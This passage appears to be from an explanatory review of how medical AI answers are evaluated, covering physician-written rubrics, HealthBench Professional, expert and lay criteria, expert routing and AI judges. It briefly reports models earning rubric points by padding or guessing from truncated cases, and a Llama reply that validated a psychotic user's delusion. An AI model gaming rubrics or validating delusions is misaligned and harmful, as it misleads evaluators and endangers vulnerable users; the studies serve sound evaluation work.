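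GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese criteria, and specialists accepted 80.7% of them and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians then reviewed each rubric and approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes. Drafting with the model saved a lot of work, but a flawed criterion is easier to correct than a missing one is to notice. When the reviewers applied the finished rubrics, they gave the same verdict on only 75.6% of items, for a kappa of 0.51.

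OpenAI's later test, *HealthBench Professional* (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), addresses the missing end user by making physicians the users. Physicians held conversations with a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, and about a third of these were deliberate attempts to expose weaknesses. At least three physicians wrote and revised each rubric over three rounds, which should catch more omissions than one physician would. The test has 525 cases, and its scores are adjusted for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026), so models gain less by padding their answers.

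In this test, GPT-5.4 in the clinicians' version of ChatGPT scored 59.0, and physicians who wrote their own answers with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) points out that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. But OpenAI also deliberately included many cases that were difficult for its recent models, which should have favoured the physicians. The physicians may have scored lower because they left out things that matter, or because the rubrics reward thoroughness that physicians don't consider necessary. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

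By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example responses for OpenAI, which turns their feedback into rubrics. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also reports that a panel of physicians rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses higher than those written by other physicians. This makes it less likely that the model scores well only because it satisfies the rubrics. However, physicians both set the standard and judged the answers. OpenAI gives no evidence on whether patients understood the advice, followed it or were better off.

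### What experts, lay users and models think to check

Rubric writers can miss fewer criteria by asking people who notice different things. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked three groups to write criteria for the same tasks in nutrition and mathematics teaching: experts in each field, lay people who had sought such experts' help, and five AI models. Each group wrote criteria after reading the prompt, then again after reading a response.

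The experts focused on facts, common misconceptions and the person's long-term benefit. The lay users cared more about clear presentation and whether they could use the answer soon. The AI models mostly wrote procedural checks on whether a response did what the prompt asked.

For the ibuprofen question, a pharmacist might write a criterion about warfarin before seeing either answer. The woman might want the answer to say what she can take for her back tonight. An AI model might check whether the answer addresses both ibuprofen and back pain, and the dangerous answer does address both.

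After reading a response, all three groups tended to write criteria about features it contained, and their criteria became more alike. This is a reason to consult experts before showing them any output, so that a fluent answer doesn't determine what they look for. But reading the response also prompted experts to add criteria about its errors, and lay users to add criteria about its gaps. The AI models added neither kind. A developer should therefore ask people for criteria both before and after they see a response, and be wary of having a model write a rubric based on a response that may be wrong.

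Szymanski and colleagues use these differences to propose a workflow in which each group contributes at the stage where it is most useful. Their evidence is a qualitative comparison of criteria, which more strongly supports the idea that the groups notice different things than the claim that a combined rubric gives better scores, and such a rubric would still omit criteria that no group thought of.

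### Saving experts for the hard cases

Experts' time goes further if they see only the items that others can't settle. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, tested a version of this with transcripts of mathematics tutoring. The task was to sort tutors' remarks into 30 categories, not to judge AI answers. Two experienced educators had written an early set of instructions, which six AI models from different companies applied to 6,595 remarks. The researchers measured the models' disagreement about each remark as

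$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of the *n* models that chose category *c*. If all six models choose the same category, *D* is 0. It is 0.39 if they split evenly between two categories, and 1 if each chooses a different one.

The two experts each labelled 60 contested remarks and explained their choices, without seeing the models' answers. GPT-5.6 Sol used the explanations to rewrite the instructions. The researchers then tested several sets of instructions on 4,032 other remarks that the experts had already labelled.

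| Instructions given to the AI models | Match with experts' labels | Extra time per expert |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% | None |
| Rewritten by AI alone | 53.1% | None |
| AI's revisions, edited by experts (best version) | 53.7% | 0.9 hours |
| Rewritten from experts' answers to AI's questions (best version) | 60.5% | 3.0 hours |
| Rewritten from experts' labels and explanations | 64.9% | 2.8 hours |
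| Revised by the experts over six months | 57.8% | About 300 hours, including labelling |

Editing the AI's revisions barely helped, probably because the AI had guessed which side of each dispute the experts would take. This is some reason to be cautious about the Japanese rubrics, which specialists also edited from AI drafts, although those specialists had a translation to compare with each draft.

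The labels and explanations worked impressively well, but this doesn't show that experts can do six months' work in three hours. The same two experts had already spent six months learning to apply these categories, and their own labels served as the answer key. The study also had no comparison in which experts explained randomly chosen remarks, so the gain may have come from asking experts for reasons, and choosing contested remarks may have added little.

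Disagreement among the models helped identify difficult material. With the early instructions, the F1 score was 0.30 for the ten categories on which the models disagreed most and 0.66 for the ten on which they disagreed least. Even the best instructions raised the latter score only to 0.73, so a developer who treated agreement as proof of accuracy would have accepted many wrong labels.

The same idea can be applied to preference labels, as in RLTHF, a training method that sends only a small share of comparisons to people. Suppose a developer has AI judges label 1,000 pairs of responses. The judges all agree on 700, and the developer sends the other 300 to an expert who is right 90% of the time. If the unanimous verdicts are wrong 9% of the time, as in Kohli's main dataset, they contain 63 errors and the expert's labels contain 30, so about two-thirds of the errors are in pairs that no expert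 saw.

The developer can look for these shared errors by also sending the expert a random sample of the unanimous pairs. A sample of 100 would contain about nine errors. The expert would also mislabel about ten pairs, so a second expert should look at those where she and the AI judges disagree. This reduces the savings, but without the sample the developer wouldn't know how often the AI judges are wrong when they agree.

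### AI judges in place of experts

Early evidence for replacing experts entirely with AI judges was discouraging. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of responses to 25 prompts in their own field. AI judges agreed with the dietitians' overall preferences 68% of the time and with the psychologists' 64% of the time. However, those AI judges are now two years out of date, and some of the disagreement may not reflect errors on their part, since InstructGPT's human contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

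A more recent study reports much closer agreement, but with different people. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) examined how chatbots respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. They turned 16 published case descriptions into user messages and collected four models' responses to each. In one message, a user described green shadows that were trying to kill him and steal his powers. Llama advised him to build a protective barrier, which could be "physical or metaphysical".

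Three clinical psychologists and two psychiatrists helped write seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response validated a delusion or failed to suggest professional help. Two people answered all seven for each of the 64 responses and agreed well (a kappa of 0.80). They settled their disagreements together to produce the gold labels. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with these labels at a kappa of 0.75, Qwen at 0.68 and Kimi at 0.56. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, so adding the other two models to Gemini didn't improve agreement.

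Neither of the two human raters had clinical training, so the study shows that AI judges can apply clinicians' rules much as lay people do, but not that they can match clinicians. As in VERA-MH, the rules are easier to apply when the questions are specific. Gemini agreed perfectly with the gold labels on whether a response suggested professional help, but the three-judge majority's agreement was only 0.34 on whether a response embellished a delusion. A psychiatrist might well recognise embellishment that both the lay raters and the AI judges missed.

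The rules could also be wrong for some users. Any practical advice other than a referral counts as a fault, so a response that told a frightened man to phone his sister would presumably lose marks. The researchers chose this rule because nobody has shown that chatbots can safely advise people with psychosis. Some clinicians might still consider the phone call good advice, and an AI judge that applied the rule perfectly would penalize it.

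*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, September 2026) was a larger test that compared AI judges with physicians. It collected 9,217 scores that 11 physicians had given to answers by clinicians and AI models in earlier studies. Three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5, scored answers from five tasks using the published rubrics. The researchers also trained a smaller model, PrecepTron, on two to 46 physician-scored cases per task.

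| Task | Physicians with one another | Best leading model with physicians | Did PrecepTron match the physicians' agreement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic cases from a medical journal | 92% | 87% | Yes |
| NEJM Healer cases | 77% | 82% | Yes |
| Emergency department cases | 88% | 91% | Yes |
| "Landmark" diagnostic cases | 67% | 68% | No |
| Decisions about managing patients | 95% | 84% | No |

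No leading model matched the physicians on all five tasks, and the best model differed from task to task. On the landmark cases, Gemini's judgments agreed with the physicians' 68% of the time, while Claude's and GPT-5's agreed about 30% of the time. The average score for the same answers ranged from 57% to 74% depending on the judge. A developer needs some physicians' scores on a new task to tell which judge to trust.

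Training on those scores can also improve the judge. On the landmark cases, training on 93 scored answers from two cases raised the smaller model's agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. This is good evidence that a few expert labels can improve a judge considerably, though much of the testing used the same kinds of task, and often the same physicians, as the training.

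PrecepTron also reproduces its physicians' grading habits. Buckley and colleagues suspect that it gave one generous score because it was trained to match a lenient physician's grading. They suggest training separate judges on generalists' and specialists' scores, which would show cheaply whether the choice of panel changes a result, but not which panel was right.

A judge that matched the physicians perfectly would also reproduce faults in the rubric. When Buckley and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the first 50 tokens of each patient-management case, roughly 40 words, it still earned at least 80% of the points on four of the five questions. Some of the questions themselves contained important details, but the researchers also suspect that good guesses can earn points under the rubrics.
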